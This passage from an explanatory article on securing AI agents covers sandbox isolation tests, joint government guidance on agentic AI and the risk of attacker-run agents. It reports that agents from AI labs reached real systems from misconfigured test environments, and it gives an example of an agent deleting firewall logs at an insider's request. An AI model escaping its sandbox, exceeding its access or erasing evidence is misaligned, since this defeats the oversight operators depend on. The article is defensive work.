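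In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories reached real systems from misconfigured test environments, so operators need to verify isolation even when they designed it themselves. They can put a fake credential on the machine, then try from inside the sandbox to read the credential, write outside the project, contact an unapproved address and look up an unapproved domain name. Each attempt should fail. The test is worth repeating after updates, since a missing package can disable Claude Code's sandbox.

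### Official guidance

Six government agencies from five countries, among them CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published joint advice in May 2026. Much of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) consists of general principles, such as giving agents as few privileges as possible. Some of it is specific enough to test:

- Agents should run in isolated environments where they can't write to logs.
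- Credentials should expire when the job is complete.
- Different agents should read information and carry out actions.
- The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent should have no say in this.

An example in the guidance closely resembles the hospital's patching agent. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Without write access to the logs, it could still have installed the patch but could not have removed the evidence. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

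The guidance gives network egress as an example of what may need human approval, but has no separate rule for name lookups. A coding agent may contact package registries dozens of times a day, so requiring approval for each connection would soon cause approval fatigue. Approving a short list of domains once, and asking only about new ones, seems more practical.

The agencies refer to the zero trust architecture of NIST, the US standards institute, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. For agents, they recommend checking permissions at every request. Otherwise, an agent could keep using the permissions it received at start-up after someone has compromised one of its tools.

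### Agents that the defender doesn't run

These controls apply only to agents that the defender runs. The PaperCut attacker chose the attacking agents' tools and network connections, and victims could not sandbox those agents. The advisory and the patch were public, so the agents needed no special access to read them.

Organisations can restrict the software that attackers target. One that gave its PaperCut server fewer privileges than the default and kept it separate from the domain's administrator accounts would have limited what the attacker gained, even without installing the patch.

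Restrictions on the defender's own agents can also do harm if they slow down patching. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems, which excludes installing updates on a hospital's servers. But a hospital that relies only on its staff may take more than a month to patch, as half of the cases in Verizon's figures did, and an attacker's agent can use the same advisory throughout that time. A reasonable compromise is to let a sandboxed agent read advisories and prepare the updates within minutes, and to have an administrator start the installation.
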